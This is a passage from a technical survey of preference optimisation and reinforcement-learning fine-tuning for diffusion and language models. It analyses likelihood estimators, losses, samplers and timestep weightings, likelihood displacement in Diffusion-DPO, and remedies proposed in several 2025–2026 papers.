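where $y$ is $+1$ for a good response and $-1$ for a bad one, and $\lambda$ can give the two classes different weights. The baseline $\hat b$ is the mean of $\hat r$ over the batch. It replaces the KL divergence in the original method, which would be too expensive to estimate for every prompt.

This loss is less sensitive to random error than DPO's. The logistic function is convex below zero and concave above it, so symmetric noise causes no bias at zero. Elsewhere, the bias is at most about $0.048\,\beta^2v$ for small variances and $\lambda=1$, where $v$ is the variance of $\hat r-\hat b$. The maximum for $-\log\sigma$ is $0.125\,\beta^2v$, and DPO's score contains noise from two responses instead of one. ELBO-KTO also uses VRPO's variance-reduction methods, with four or eight draws per response and the same masks for both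 models.

Jindal and colleagues prove that, among baselines shared across a batch, the batch mean minimises the random error of the centred scores. With independent draws, the baseline multiplies their variance by $(m-1)/m$, where $m$ is the batch size, which is a reduction of only 12.5% for their batches of eight. In tests with three settings, the baseline raised the win rate against LLaDA by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points. Most of this gain probably comes from centring the scores, which keeps the responses in the range where the loss has a useful gradient.

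An automatic judge compared each model's answers with those of LLaDA-8B-Instruct on held-out prompts from two preference datasets:

| Answers | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| The dataset's preferred answers | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| The dataset's rejected answers | 47.3% | 40.0% |

A second judge gave ELBO-KTO similar results. Jindal and colleagues caution that the comparison with LLaDA 1.5 is not like for like, because ELBO-KTO trained on other examples from the same datasets as the test prompts, while LLaDA 1.5 trained on different data. Running VRPO on UltraFeedback, which contains pairs, would have tested the two losses directly. Removing good examples from the training data did much more harm than removing bad ones.

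### Upper bounds for negative advantages

SPG uses an upper bound on the log-likelihood for responses with negative advantages because lowering an ELBO does not guarantee a lower likelihood. Random error is a particular problem for upper bounds of this kind because they usually require the logarithm of an average.

The power-mean inequality gives a simple bound of this kind. Let $w$ be the probability of a text under one order of revealing its tokens. The likelihood is the average of $w$ over orders, and for any $k\ge1$

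$$\log\mathbb E[w]\;\le\;\frac1k\log\mathbb E\big[w^k\big]$$

In practice, a method must replace the average on the right with one over a few random orders. The logarithm curves downwards, so the estimate is too low on average. In the two-token example, where $w$ is 0.2 or 0.05, a calculation with $k=2$ gives:

| Quantity | Average value |
|---|---|
| ELBO | $-2.30$ |
| True log-likelihood | $-2.08$ |
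| Upper bound, estimated from one order | $-2.30$ |
| Upper bound, estimated from two orders | $-2.11$ |
| Upper bound, estimated from four orders | $-2.00$ |
| Upper bound, exact | $-1.93$ |

With one draw, the estimated upper bound equals the estimated ELBO, because $\tfrac1k\log w^k=\log w$. An update that lowers this estimated bound therefore has the same weakness as one that lowers the ELBO. In this example, the estimate needs more than two draws to exceed the true value even on average.

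These numbers do not apply to SPG because its bound is more complex. SPG also has to approximate its bound, but it scored higher than FPO in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark tests.

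## Controlled comparisons of the estimators

Methods that estimate the ratio differently usually also differ in their loss, sampler or training data, so it is hard to judge the estimate itself from their benchmark scores. Choi and colleagues tried to separate these factors in the ICML 2026 paper that introduced Proximal Advantage Regression (PAR). They conclude that how the likelihood is estimated matters most, well ahead of the loss. Their data do show a large gain in training efficiency, but much of it comes from the sampler that the denoising-error estimate permits.

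### Losses, estimates and samplers

The main experiments train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward. Each run estimates the log-likelihood either from the stored denoising path or from denoising errors on the finished image. The SDE sampler takes 40 steps and the ODE sampler takes 10. Only the denoising-error estimate works with both samplers, because an ODE step has no probability density.

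The simplest of the four losses is the exact policy gradient (EPG):

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\bar\rho\,A\,\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),\qquad A=r-\text{mean}(r)$$

As in PAR, $\bar\rho$ is the endpoint ratio to the old policy, held constant when computing gradients. Compared with GRPO, EPG drops clipping and the division by the standard deviation. Proximal exact policy gradient (PEPG) adds a penalty of $(\beta/\eta)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})$, which keeps each update close to the old policy. Multiplying everything by $\eta/\beta$ gives

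$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_{\text{old}}}\Big[\rho\Big(\frac{\eta}{\beta}A-\log\bar\rho\Big)\Big]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

(The paper prints the weight of the added penalty as $1/\eta$, but its final loss does not follow from that weight.) The remaining methods in the set are PAR and GRPO.

With exact likelihoods, EPG, PEPG and PAR have the same optimum, but the experiments stop far short of it. At the published $\beta=0.001$, the optimal log-ratios of images with rewards 1 and 0 differ by 1,000. With $\eta=0.0001$, 360 ideal rounds of PEPG or PAR would produce a difference of only about 35. The shared optimum therefore can't explain why the losses perform alike. A likelier reason is that their updates are all small and in similar directions.

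### Does the estimate matter most?

The table gives the GenEval results. The fourth column is the number of gradient steps per batch of images, where the paper lists it.

| Loss | Estimate | Sampler | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Path | SDE | – | 0.92 | 21.39 | 4.55 |
| EPG | Path, with guidance | SDE | – | 0.95 | 22.48 | 5.12 |
| EPG | Denoising error | SDE | 1 | 0.90 | 22.00 | 5.03 |
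| EPG | Denoising error | ODE | 2 | 0.96 | 22.77 | 5.33 |
| PEPG | Denoising error | SDE | 2 | 0.96 | 23.25 | 5.47 |
| PEPG | Denoising error | ODE | 2 | 0.96 | 22.85 | 5.33 |
| PAR | Denoising error | SDE | 1 | 0.94 | 22.79 | 5.26 |
| PAR | Denoising error | ODE | 2 | 0.96 | 22.97 | 5.42 |
| GRPO | Denoising error | ODE | – | 0.94 | 22.45 | 5.10 |

EPG is the only loss that was run with both estimates. With the SDE sampler and no guidance, the path estimate reached 0.92 on GenEval. The denoising-error estimate reached 0.90 but gave better PickScores and aesthetic scores, and its run was the only one in the study that needed gradient clipping. With ODE sampling, the denoising-error estimate reached 0.96 on GenEval, but that run took two gradient steps per batch instead of one, so the sampler may not account for the whole gain.

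PEPG allows a cleaner test of the sampler because both of its runs took two steps. The runs tied on GenEval, and the SDE run did better on the other scores. The loss also seems to matter in some conditions. EPG and PAR both took one step per batch with SDE sampling and the denoising-error estimate, but their scores differed by 0.04, twice the difference between the two estimates under EPG.

The evidence that the loss hardly matters is better with ODE sampling, where three repeat runs gave $0.95\pm0.01$ for PEPG and $0.96\pm0.00$ for PAR. The repeats also give reason to be cautious about the secondary scores. In the main results, PAR scores 0.300 on HPS, the model of human preference, but its three repeats average 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.009.

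### Where the speed-up comes from

The final GenEval scores are close to the maximum, so training time distinguishes the methods better. Choi and colleagues report that PEPG with denoising errors and ODE sampling raises GenEval from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU hours. By their estimate, this is 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, which doesn't use likelihood ratios.

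The starting score of 0.24 is for the base model without guidance. With guidance, which is how people normally use it, the model scores 0.63. According to the paper's appendix, the GenEval evaluations of trained models used guidance, so 0.63 would be the matching starting score.

| Method | Sampling steps | Network evaluations per image | GPU hours to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 10, SDE with guidance | 20 | 423 |
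| Denoising error, SDE | 40 | 40 | About 340 |
| Denoising error, ODE | 10 | 10 | 90 |

The figure of 340 hours follows from the reported speed-up of 1.24 times over Flow-GRPO with SDE sampling. With ODE sampling, the speed-up is 4.68 times. Switching from SDE to ODE sampling therefore makes training about 3.8 times faster, which is close to the ratio of 40 steps to 10. Both versions needed a similar number of training prompts, so the ODE sampler made images faster to generate but not more informative.

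Random sampling can take less compute than this. Xue and colleagues compared ODE and SDE sampling for Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), which also trains on denoising errors, and found very similar rewards. Their standard sampler is an advanced SDE solver that needs only 14 steps. The path estimate can't use such solvers without modification because it requires simple Gaussian steps with known probabilities.

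The estimate itself probably helps too. The denoising-error run with SDE sampling used twice as many network evaluations per image as Flow-GRPO but finished sooner, so it needed far fewer images. However, Flow-GRPO also used guidance, clipping and a different loss. EPG with the path estimate took 750 GPU hours and reached only 0.93, so two methods based on step probabilities can differ in GPU hours by almost a factor of two.

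The comparison with DiffusionNFT has a similar weakness. PEPG took two gradient steps per batch and DiffusionNFT took one, which could account for much of the twofold difference.

### Three timestep weightings

Choi and colleagues tested three timestep weightings for the denoising-error estimate, all applied to the squared velocity error $\|v_\theta-v\|^2$:

- Path-KL weighting multiplies the error by $(1-t)/t$. This is the ELBO weighting, the only one of the three that follows from the likelihood.
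- Simple weighting multiplies it by 1.
- Adaptive weighting multiplies it by $t$ and divides it by the average absolute velocity error. The code treats the divisor as a constant when computing gradients, so samples with large errors do not dominate the update.

The difference is easiest to see in numbers. The adaptive row is a calculation for standard normal data and an ideal network.

| Weighting | $t=0.1$ (little noise) | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.9$ (much noise) |
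|---|---|---|---|
| Path-KL | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Simple | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.02 |

Each weighting had two runs, one estimating the log-likelihood from a single noise level and one averaging over all the sampling steps. Both path-KL runs were unstable, while the other four trained well. Since averaging did not stabilize path-KL, the random choice of a noise level is probably not the main cause of the instability. With ten evenly spaced steps, path-KL puts 47% of its total weight on the least noisy step.

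Other groups report the same pattern. Xue and colleagues found that weights of 1 or $t$ worked better than $(1-t)/t$. In *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a weight of $1-t$ made training collapse, and giving more weight to high noise made it steadier. All of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

One plausible explanation is that high-noise steps determine the objects in an image and their positions, which GenEval measures, while low-noise steps mostly refine detail. Xue and colleagues attribute their result to the known mismatch between likelihood and visual quality.

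The weighting test used the PEPG loss, which may have made path-KL look worse. PEPG multiplies each image's gradient by $\eta A/\beta-\log\bar\rho$, and at the published settings the first term is at most 0.1 for rewards between 0 and 1. An estimated log-ratio above 0.1 therefore reverses the update even for the best image in a group. At $t=0.1$, path-KL multiplies every change in the squared error by nine, which makes these reversals much more likely. Path-KL might have trained well with a lower learning rate or another loss.

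### A useful signal or an accurate likelihood

Choi and colleagues write that the quality of the likelihood estimator is central, but they judge their estimates by how well a model trains with them and do not compare any with an exact log-likelihood. The $(1-t)/t$ weighting, which has the strongest case for being accurate, ranked last by that standard. In the small flow models of Han, Sun and Lin, the same weighting usually gave the most accurate likelihoods.

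Adaptive weighting departs further from a likelihood than changing $w(t)$ would. If training shrinks all velocity errors by the same factor, the adaptively weighted error falls at half the rate its gradient implies, because the gradient is computed with the divisor held constant. The value and the gradient therefore can't both come from the same log-probability. The main comparison nevertheless used this weighting for all its denoising-error results.

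The weighting also complicates the comparison with the path estimate. Under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the log transition ratio weights a squared change in velocity by $(1-t)/t$, which is also the likelihood weighting. The main experiments thus compare a path estimate that has this weighting with denoising errors that don't. The path run that reached 0.92 and the unstable path-KL runs are the closest match in weighting, but they also differ in loss and sampler.

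TempFlow-GRPO, a 2025 variant of Flow-GRPO, keeps the transition ratios but weights the timesteps differently. Xue and colleagues list its GenEval score as 0.97 and its speed as 2.8 times that of Flow-GRPO. Some of the apparent advantage of denoising errors may therefore come from better timestep weights.

The path estimate was also at a disadvantage because the SDE runs used a noise level of 0.7. This adds less noise than the forward process does, which makes the path ratio a worse guide to the endpoint ratio.

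### DiffusionNFT: training without a ratio

DiffusionNFT takes the idea of a useful training signal to its conclusion and never estimates a likelihood. It generates a group of images with the old policy and turns each reward into a grade between 0 and 1:

$$g=\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $Z$ is a scale such as the standard deviation of all rewards. Zheng and colleagues interpret $g$ as the probability that an image belongs to a set of good images, and $1-g$ as the probability that it belongs to a set of bad ones. In principle one could train a separate model on each set. DiffusionNFT instead builds both from the network in training and the old policy:

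$$v^+=v_{\text{old}}+b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),\qquad v^-=v_{\text{old}}-b\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})$$

The constant $b$ is about 1 for stable training or 0.1 for faster progress (the paper calls it $\beta$). After adding fresh noise to each finished image, training minimises

$$g\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-g)\,\|v^--v\|^2$$

Training moves $v_\theta$ towards the true velocity $v$ for a good image, but for a bad image it moves the reflected velocity $v^-$ towards $v$, which pushes $v_\theta$ to the other side of the old policy. The two effects cancel for an image of average reward, where $g=0.5$.

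Multiplying out the squares shows how close this is to methods that do use the denoising-error estimate:

$$\|v_{\text{old}}-v\|^2+2b\,(2g-1)\,\langle v_{\text{old}}-v,\;v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\rangle+b^2\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model. In the second term, $2g-1$ is a clipped advantage, and at the start of a round the term's gradient is $b$ times that of AWM's unweighted loss with the same advantage. The last term penalizes moving away from the old policy. It is positive for both good and bad images, so the loss always has a minimum, whereas AWM's loss can fall without limit when advantages are negative.

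Zheng and colleagues say that their method avoids the systematic bias of likelihood approximations. It uses no likelihood ratio, but its first update points in the same direction as an update based on denoising errors.

A short calculation also shows what log-ratio the method aims for. Let $\alpha(x_t)$ be the average grade of the images that the old policy could have turned into the noisy state $x_t$. With unlimited data and capacity, the optimal velocity corresponds to the score

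$$\nabla_x\log p_t^{\text{old}}(x_t)+\frac2b\,\nabla_x\,\alpha(x_t)$$

For a finished image, $\alpha$ equals $g$, so the target is the old policy multiplied by $\exp(2g/b)$, which is the KL-penalised solution with the old policy as the reference and a penalty strength of $b/2$. At higher noise, the exact solution would use the log of the average of $\exp(2g/b)$, which is the soft value divided by the penalty strength, while DiffusionNFT uses the average of $2g/b$. For a state that leads to a grade of 1 or 0 with equal probability, the exact value at $b=1$ is 1.43 and DiffusionNFT's is 1. The difference grows as $b$ shrinks.

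In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 iterations without guidance, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 with guidance. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time. Removing the loss on bad images made the rewards collapse almost immediately. Fully replacing the old policy after every round also caused collapse, so DiffusionNFT updates the old policy as a moving average of the trained model.

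Han and colleagues apply the same pair of velocities to a fixed set of preferred and rejected images. When the reference model had generated the images, their method scored 0.84 on GenEval and 0.87 on text rendering, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for Flow-DPO. With images from other sources, it still had the best GenEval score, but plain training on the preferred images scored higher on several reward models. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to models that predict an average velocity.

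### Other groups, larger models and video

AWM and DiffusionNFT, which come from different research groups, both support the finding that training on noised copies of finished images is faster than Flow-GRPO. Neither replicates the separate comparisons of loss, likelihood estimate and sampler. The reported speed-up also varies widely. For AWM on GenEval, Xue and colleagues report a 16.5-fold speed-up in their results table and an 8-fold speed-up in the caption of their overview figure.

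When Choi and colleagues reran AWM, it scored 0.89 on GenEval and 0.80 on text rendering, compared with the 0.985 and 0.96 its developers report. Training on denoising errors therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, though the rerun may have been too short or poorly tuned.

FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, is almost five times as large as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On this model, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's scores with 8.5 times less computation for text rendering and 6.8 times less for PickScore, compared with 19 and 35 times less on the smaller model. Choi and colleagues also raised the GenEval score of FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.93. This shows that their method transfers to the larger model, but it does not test the path estimate because they report no run using that estimate on FLUX.1-dev. They leave video experiments to future work.

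### What the scores can measure

GenEval is both the training reward and the main test in these comparisons. Results on object types and counts absent from training give some evidence that the gains generalize. On these, PEPG scored 0.93, Flow-GRPO 0.90 and the base model 0.64. But a high GenEval score can accompany worse pictures. EPG with the path estimate scored 0.92 on GenEval, but its aesthetic score was 4.55, compared with 5.36 for the guided base model. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, training a model on PickScore with Flow-GRPO lowered its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54.

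Some of the evaluation scores were also part of the training reward, so they are not independent checks. For text rendering, Choi and colleagues trained on a mixture of rewards that included PickScore and HPS, then compared the result with a Flow-GRPO model trained for text rendering alone. Their model's higher PickScore and HPS scores are therefore unsurprising. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward were also all trained on human choices between generated images, so they may make the same errors.

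Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not measure diversity. A model that generates nearly the same image for every random seed could score well on every metric in their tables.

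## Why the estimated ratio can improve while the images get worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both the preferred and the rejected image, as long as its error grows faster on the rejected one. The corresponding fall in the probability of preferred outputs is called likelihood displacement. It doesn't require a flawed reward model, unlike the over-optimisation that failed clipping causes in Flow-GRPO. It also happens in language models, whose likelihoods are exact, so estimating the ratio causes only part of the problem.

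### Two rising errors and a falling loss

Write $e_w$ and $e_l$ for the trained model's denoising errors on the preferred and the rejected image, $e_w^{\text{ref}}$ and $e_l^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, and $k$ for the product of $\beta$ and the other constants. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where

$$m=k\big[(e_l-e_l^{\text{ref}})-(e_w-e_w^{\text{ref}})\big],\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial e_w}=k\,\sigma(-m),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial e_l}=-k\,\sigma(-m)$$

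The two derivatives are equal and opposite. Lowering the preferred error by some amount is worth exactly as much as raising the rejected error by that amount, and raising both together changes nothing. The following calculation uses $k=1000$, which corresponds to a setting of $\beta=2000$:

| State of training | Preferred error | Rejected error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.69 |
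| Both errors fall | 0.197 | 0.199 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both errors rise | 0.201 | 0.203 | 2 | 0.13 |

Training can't adjust the two errors separately because both come from the same network. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be their gradients with respect to the network's weights. A small step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g_w-g_l)$, so to first order

$$\Delta e_w=-\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta e_l=\eta\big(\|g_l\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)$$

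The gap between the errors always grows, by $\eta\|g_w-g_l\|^2$. But the preferred error also rises whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle>\|g_w\|^2$, which means the gradients point in similar directions and the rejected gradient is longer. With $g_w=(1,0)$, $g_l=(2,1)$ and $\eta=0.001$, the preferred error rises by 0.001 and the rejected error by 0.003, as in the last row of the table.

Two images for the same prompt often resemble each other, so their gradients are likely to be similar. The gradient of a squared error is also proportional to the distance between the prediction and its target. As the error on the rejected image grows, its gradient tends to get larger, which makes further damage to the preferred image more likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ slows this down only once the margin is large.

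### No upper limit on the error

A squared error has a minimum but no maximum, because a prediction can always move further from its target. Suppose that, in one coordinate, a noisy state could have come from the preferred image with noise $+1$ or from the rejected image with noise $-1$. The reference model predicts 0, the average. A calculation with $k=0.5$ shows what happens as training moves the prediction:

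| Predicted noise | Preferred error | Rejected error | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 0.002 |

A prediction of 1 would be perfect for the preferred image, but the loss keeps falling as the prediction rises past 1. At 3, the network predicts three times as much noise as either image contains. Its error on the preferred image is then four times what it was before training, even though the loss is close to zero.

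The Gaussian form of a denoising step causes this overshoot. The log-density of a Gaussian with fixed variance depends on squared distance, so an exact transition ratio for the same two targets would also increase with the overshoot. A language model choosing between two tokens, by contrast, can raise the preferred token's probability from 0.5 to 0.999, for a log-ratio of 6.9 between the tokens, without ever making the preferred token less likely.

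### What exact likelihoods do not prevent

Real language models choose among many tokens, and for them an exact ratio does not prevent displacement. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the Anthropic-HH preference dataset and tracked log-likelihoods on held-out data. The table gives changes from the start of preference training:

| Method | Preferred responses | Preferred minus rejected | Unrelated responses |
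|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-11.90$ | $+14.45$ | $-27.55$ |
| IPO | $-0.95$ | $+8.48$ | $-7.82$ |
| Gate-DPO | $+1.17$ | $+8.48$ | $-1.42$ |

DPO made the preferred responses about 150,000 times less probable and still achieved a large margin, because the probability of the rejected responses fell by 26.35 log units. IPO, which regresses the margin to a finite target, avoided most of the drop in the preferred responses' probability. Gate-DPO multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks once the rejected response is improbable. With this gate, the preferred responses became more probable.

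The probabilities of a language model's outputs must add up to one, so any probability that the preferred and rejected responses lose goes to other outputs. In this experiment, the log-likelihood of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85. For a diffusion model, the exponential of an ELBO never exceeds the image's probability, so the exponentiated ELBOs of all images add up to at most one, and they can all fall together while the ELBO gap widens. Without the ELBO's timestep weighting, even that limit does not apply to the denoising errors.

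Raising the error on a rejected image therefore does not necessarily lower its probability by a corresponding amount, or at all. In the one-dimensional example, the estimate was negative for $x=0.4$ although that output had become more likely. Raising the error still changes the predictions the sampler uses to build images, so the images can get worse even if the rejected image has not become less likely.

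### Bounding the rejected term

Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple*, observed displacement when they trained one network in two opposite directions. They trained its predictions with the prompt on the recorded preferences and its predictions without the prompt on reversed labels. Guidance moves away from the unprompted prediction, so they intended this training to steer images away from what people dislike. With the Diffusion-DPO loss, the images became blurrier during training and the estimated likelihood of preferred images fell steadily. Tee and colleagues attribute the blur partly to conflicting gradients on the shared weights. The experiment therefore shows displacement in an unusually hard case and does not measure how common it is in ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

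Their remedy adapts Bounded DPO, a 2025 method for language models. In the rejected term, a mixture of the trained model and the reference model takes the trained model's place:

$$\log\frac{\lambda\,p_\theta(x^l\mid c)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}=\log\big(\lambda\rho_l+1-\lambda\big),\qquad \rho_l=\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}$$

However small $\rho_l$ becomes, this term can't fall below $\log(1-\lambda)$, which is $-2.30$ at the published $\lambda=0.9$. The gradient from the rejected image also shrinks as $\rho_l$ falls. It is 0.9 times the plain DPO gradient at the same margin when $\rho_l=1$, 0.47 times when $\rho_l=0.1$ and 0.08 times when $\rho_l=0.01$. Any further reduction in the loss has to come mainly from the preferred image.

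For diffusion models, Tee and colleagues use Hölder's inequality to replace the mixture over whole paths with an average over single steps. They then substitute denoising errors on noised images, as Diffusion-DPO does. The floor therefore applies to the estimated ratio and not to the true one. (The final printed loss lacks a minus sign before $\beta$, which would make training favour the rejected images.)

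The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2. The scores are averages over four random seeds, with 2,000 images each. Diff-BDPO uses only the bound, and Diff-SNPO adds the reversed labels.

| Method | SD1.5, PickScore | SD1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.64 | 0.12 | 22.13 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.01 | 0.30 | 22.59 | 0.98 |
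| Diff-BDPO | 21.15 | 0.32 | 22.36 | 0.99 |
| Diff-SNPO | 22.24 | 0.69 | 22.69 | 1.01 |

On these prompts, the bound alone had little effect on the PickScore, raising it slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lowering it on SDXL. On a second set of prompts, the gain over Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was larger, with a score of 21.57 compared to 21.26. With reversed labels, however, removing the bound by setting $\lambda=1$ caused a pronounced drop in quality, while the other values of $\lambda$ gave results similar to one another.

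### Limiting the rejected gradient

Diffusion-SDPO, which is unrelated to the video method SDPO despite its name, limits the gradient of the rejected sample instead of the loss. The first-order formula above shows how strong such a limit must be. If a factor $\mu$ multiplies the rejected gradient, the preferred error does not rise as long as

$$\mu\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\le\|g_w\|^2$$

In the numerical example, the largest safe factor is 0.5. With that factor, the preferred error stays at 0.200, the rejected error rises by only 0.0005, and the loss falls to 0.47 instead of 0.13. The loss falls more slowly because training can no longer reduce it partly by damaging the preferred image. If the gradients point in opposing directions, no limit is needed, because raising the rejected error also lowers the preferred error.

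A rule like this protects the preferred images in the current batch against a small step. It does not protect other images, and in the language-model experiment, other responses lost more than the preferred ones did. The rule also controls denoising errors without guaranteeing what happens to the likelihood.

### Moving the reference model

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that Diffusion-DPO stays too close to the pretrained model to find better solutions, so they periodically replace the reference model with a copy of the model being trained. Each replacement resets the margin to zero, and pairs that had stopped contributing start to push the two errors apart again.

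When Kang and colleagues replaced the reference model every 32 steps without any restriction, the reward margin and the denoising error grew together until the model diverged. As measured by the loss, the model was getting better at telling preferred images from rejected ones while image quality collapsed. They contrast this with language models, where updating the reference model tends to bring the margin back towards zero. The squared error may explain the difference. Moving a prediction from 1 to 1.1 away from its target raises the squared error by 0.21, but moving it from 3 to 3.1 away raises it by 0.61, so the same change in prediction produces a larger margin when errors are large.

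The joint fall in probability that SDPO's developers saw with videos from other generators is a related pattern.

Kang and colleagues freeze the reference model once its estimated divergence from the pretrained model exceeds a threshold. They compute the estimate on noised copies of preferred training images:

$$D\approx T\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_0,x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}\mid x_0,x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{init}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

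where $p_{\text{init}}$ is the pretrained model. Each KL term is a weighted denoising error plus a constant, so this quantity is the rise in denoising error on preferred images since training began. (The preceding line of the derivation has the opposite sign.) It is not a true KL divergence, since it would be negative if the model had improved on these images. That makes it a direct check on displacement, which may be why it works.

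They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 and generated 2,500 images from 500 test prompts:

| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 5.53 | 0.32 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 19.75 | 4.79 | $-0.39$ |
| $\beta$ of 1,000 instead of 5,000 | 21.26 | 5.55 | 0.23 |
| Updates, with a return to the pretrained model at the threshold | 21.50 | 5.57 | 0.38 |
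| Updates, frozen at the threshold | 21.88 | 5.70 | 0.58 |
| The same, with more training at high noise | 21.93 | 5.75 | 0.65 |

The run with the higher learning rate shows that a fixed reference model alone doesn't keep the images from getting worse. Training more at high noise helped only when combined with the updates. Without them, it lowered Diffusion-DPO's PickScore to 21.10. On SDXL, the full method beat Diffusion-DPO on PickScore for 68% of images but only matched it on CLIP.

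### Training without the rejected images

If rejected images cause the trouble, training could leave them out. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, do this with Diffusion-DRO, which learns from 500 highly rated images. It still needs something to push away from, and uses noisy states that a recent copy of the model generates. Leaving out the terms that don't depend on the network in training, the objective is

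$$\mathbb E\Big[\|\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\bar x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon_{\text{copy}}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2\Big]$$

where $\bar x_t$ is a noised example with noise $\bar\epsilon$, and $x_t$ is a state from the model's own sampling. The first part is ordinary fine-tuning, and the second rewards predictions that differ from the copy's. The second part has no lower limit either, and it rewards a change in any direction. Diffusion-DRO therefore stops training on a sample once its margin passes a threshold, and it replaces the copy at regular intervals. The threshold takes over the role of the logistic function in Diffusion-DPO.

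Comparing Diffusion-DRO with plain fine-tuning on the same 500 images shows what the second part adds. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Diffusion-DRO won 71% of these comparisons by PickScore, 58% by aesthetic score and 66% by CLIP. Against the released Diffusion-DPO model, it won 78% by PickScore but only 41% by CLIP, so its images followed the prompt less closely.

An automatic judge selected the 500 images, so Diffusion-DRO had information that the released Diffusion-DPO model did not. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on those images and then applied Diffusion-DPO. Against this stronger baseline, Diffusion-DRO's PickScore win rate fell to 64%, and human raters preferred Diffusion-DRO in 57% of comparisons.

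### A reference model that prefers the rejected output

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, examine a different way for the loss to fall while the preference remains wrong. Their analysis concerns exact likelihoods. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. The KL-penalised optimum satisfies

$$\delta_{p^*}=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)}{\beta}$$

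so it favours the preferred output only if $\delta_{\text{ref}}>-\big(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l)\big)/\beta$.

Suppose the rewards differ by 1, $\beta=0.5$ and the reference model makes the rejected output 148 times as probable as the preferred one, so that $\delta_{\text{ref}}=-5$. At the optimum, $\delta=-3$ and the rejected output is still 20 times as probable, even though the DPO loss for a pair with the preferred output labelled as the winner has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Making the two outputs equally probable would require a margin of 2.5, where the gradient weight is 0.08, compared with 0.5 at the start.

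Yang and colleagues' analysis establishes that neither DPO nor reinforcement learning from human feedback guarantees that the preferred output ends up more probable. But they go too far in concluding that the two methods optimise different objectives when the condition fails. The Bradley–Terry formula requires the preferred output to have the higher reward, which implies $\delta_{p^*}>\delta_{\text{ref}}$ but not $\delta_{p^*}>0$. In the example, raters who follow the formula would choose the preferred output 73% of the time, and DPO trained on those choices would stop at $\delta=-3$, which is the KL-penalised optimum.

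The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a constraint that favours this outcome. This could be counterproductive for images, because forcing the likelihood of a preferred crowd scene above that of a rejected clear sky would train the model on how much the two images differ in detail.

### Does Diffusion-DPO behave like fine-tuning?

Supervised fine-tuning trains only on the preferred images and never raises an error on purpose. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, nevertheless argue that Diffusion-DPO is similar in effect, because it minimises a bound on a forward KL divergence:

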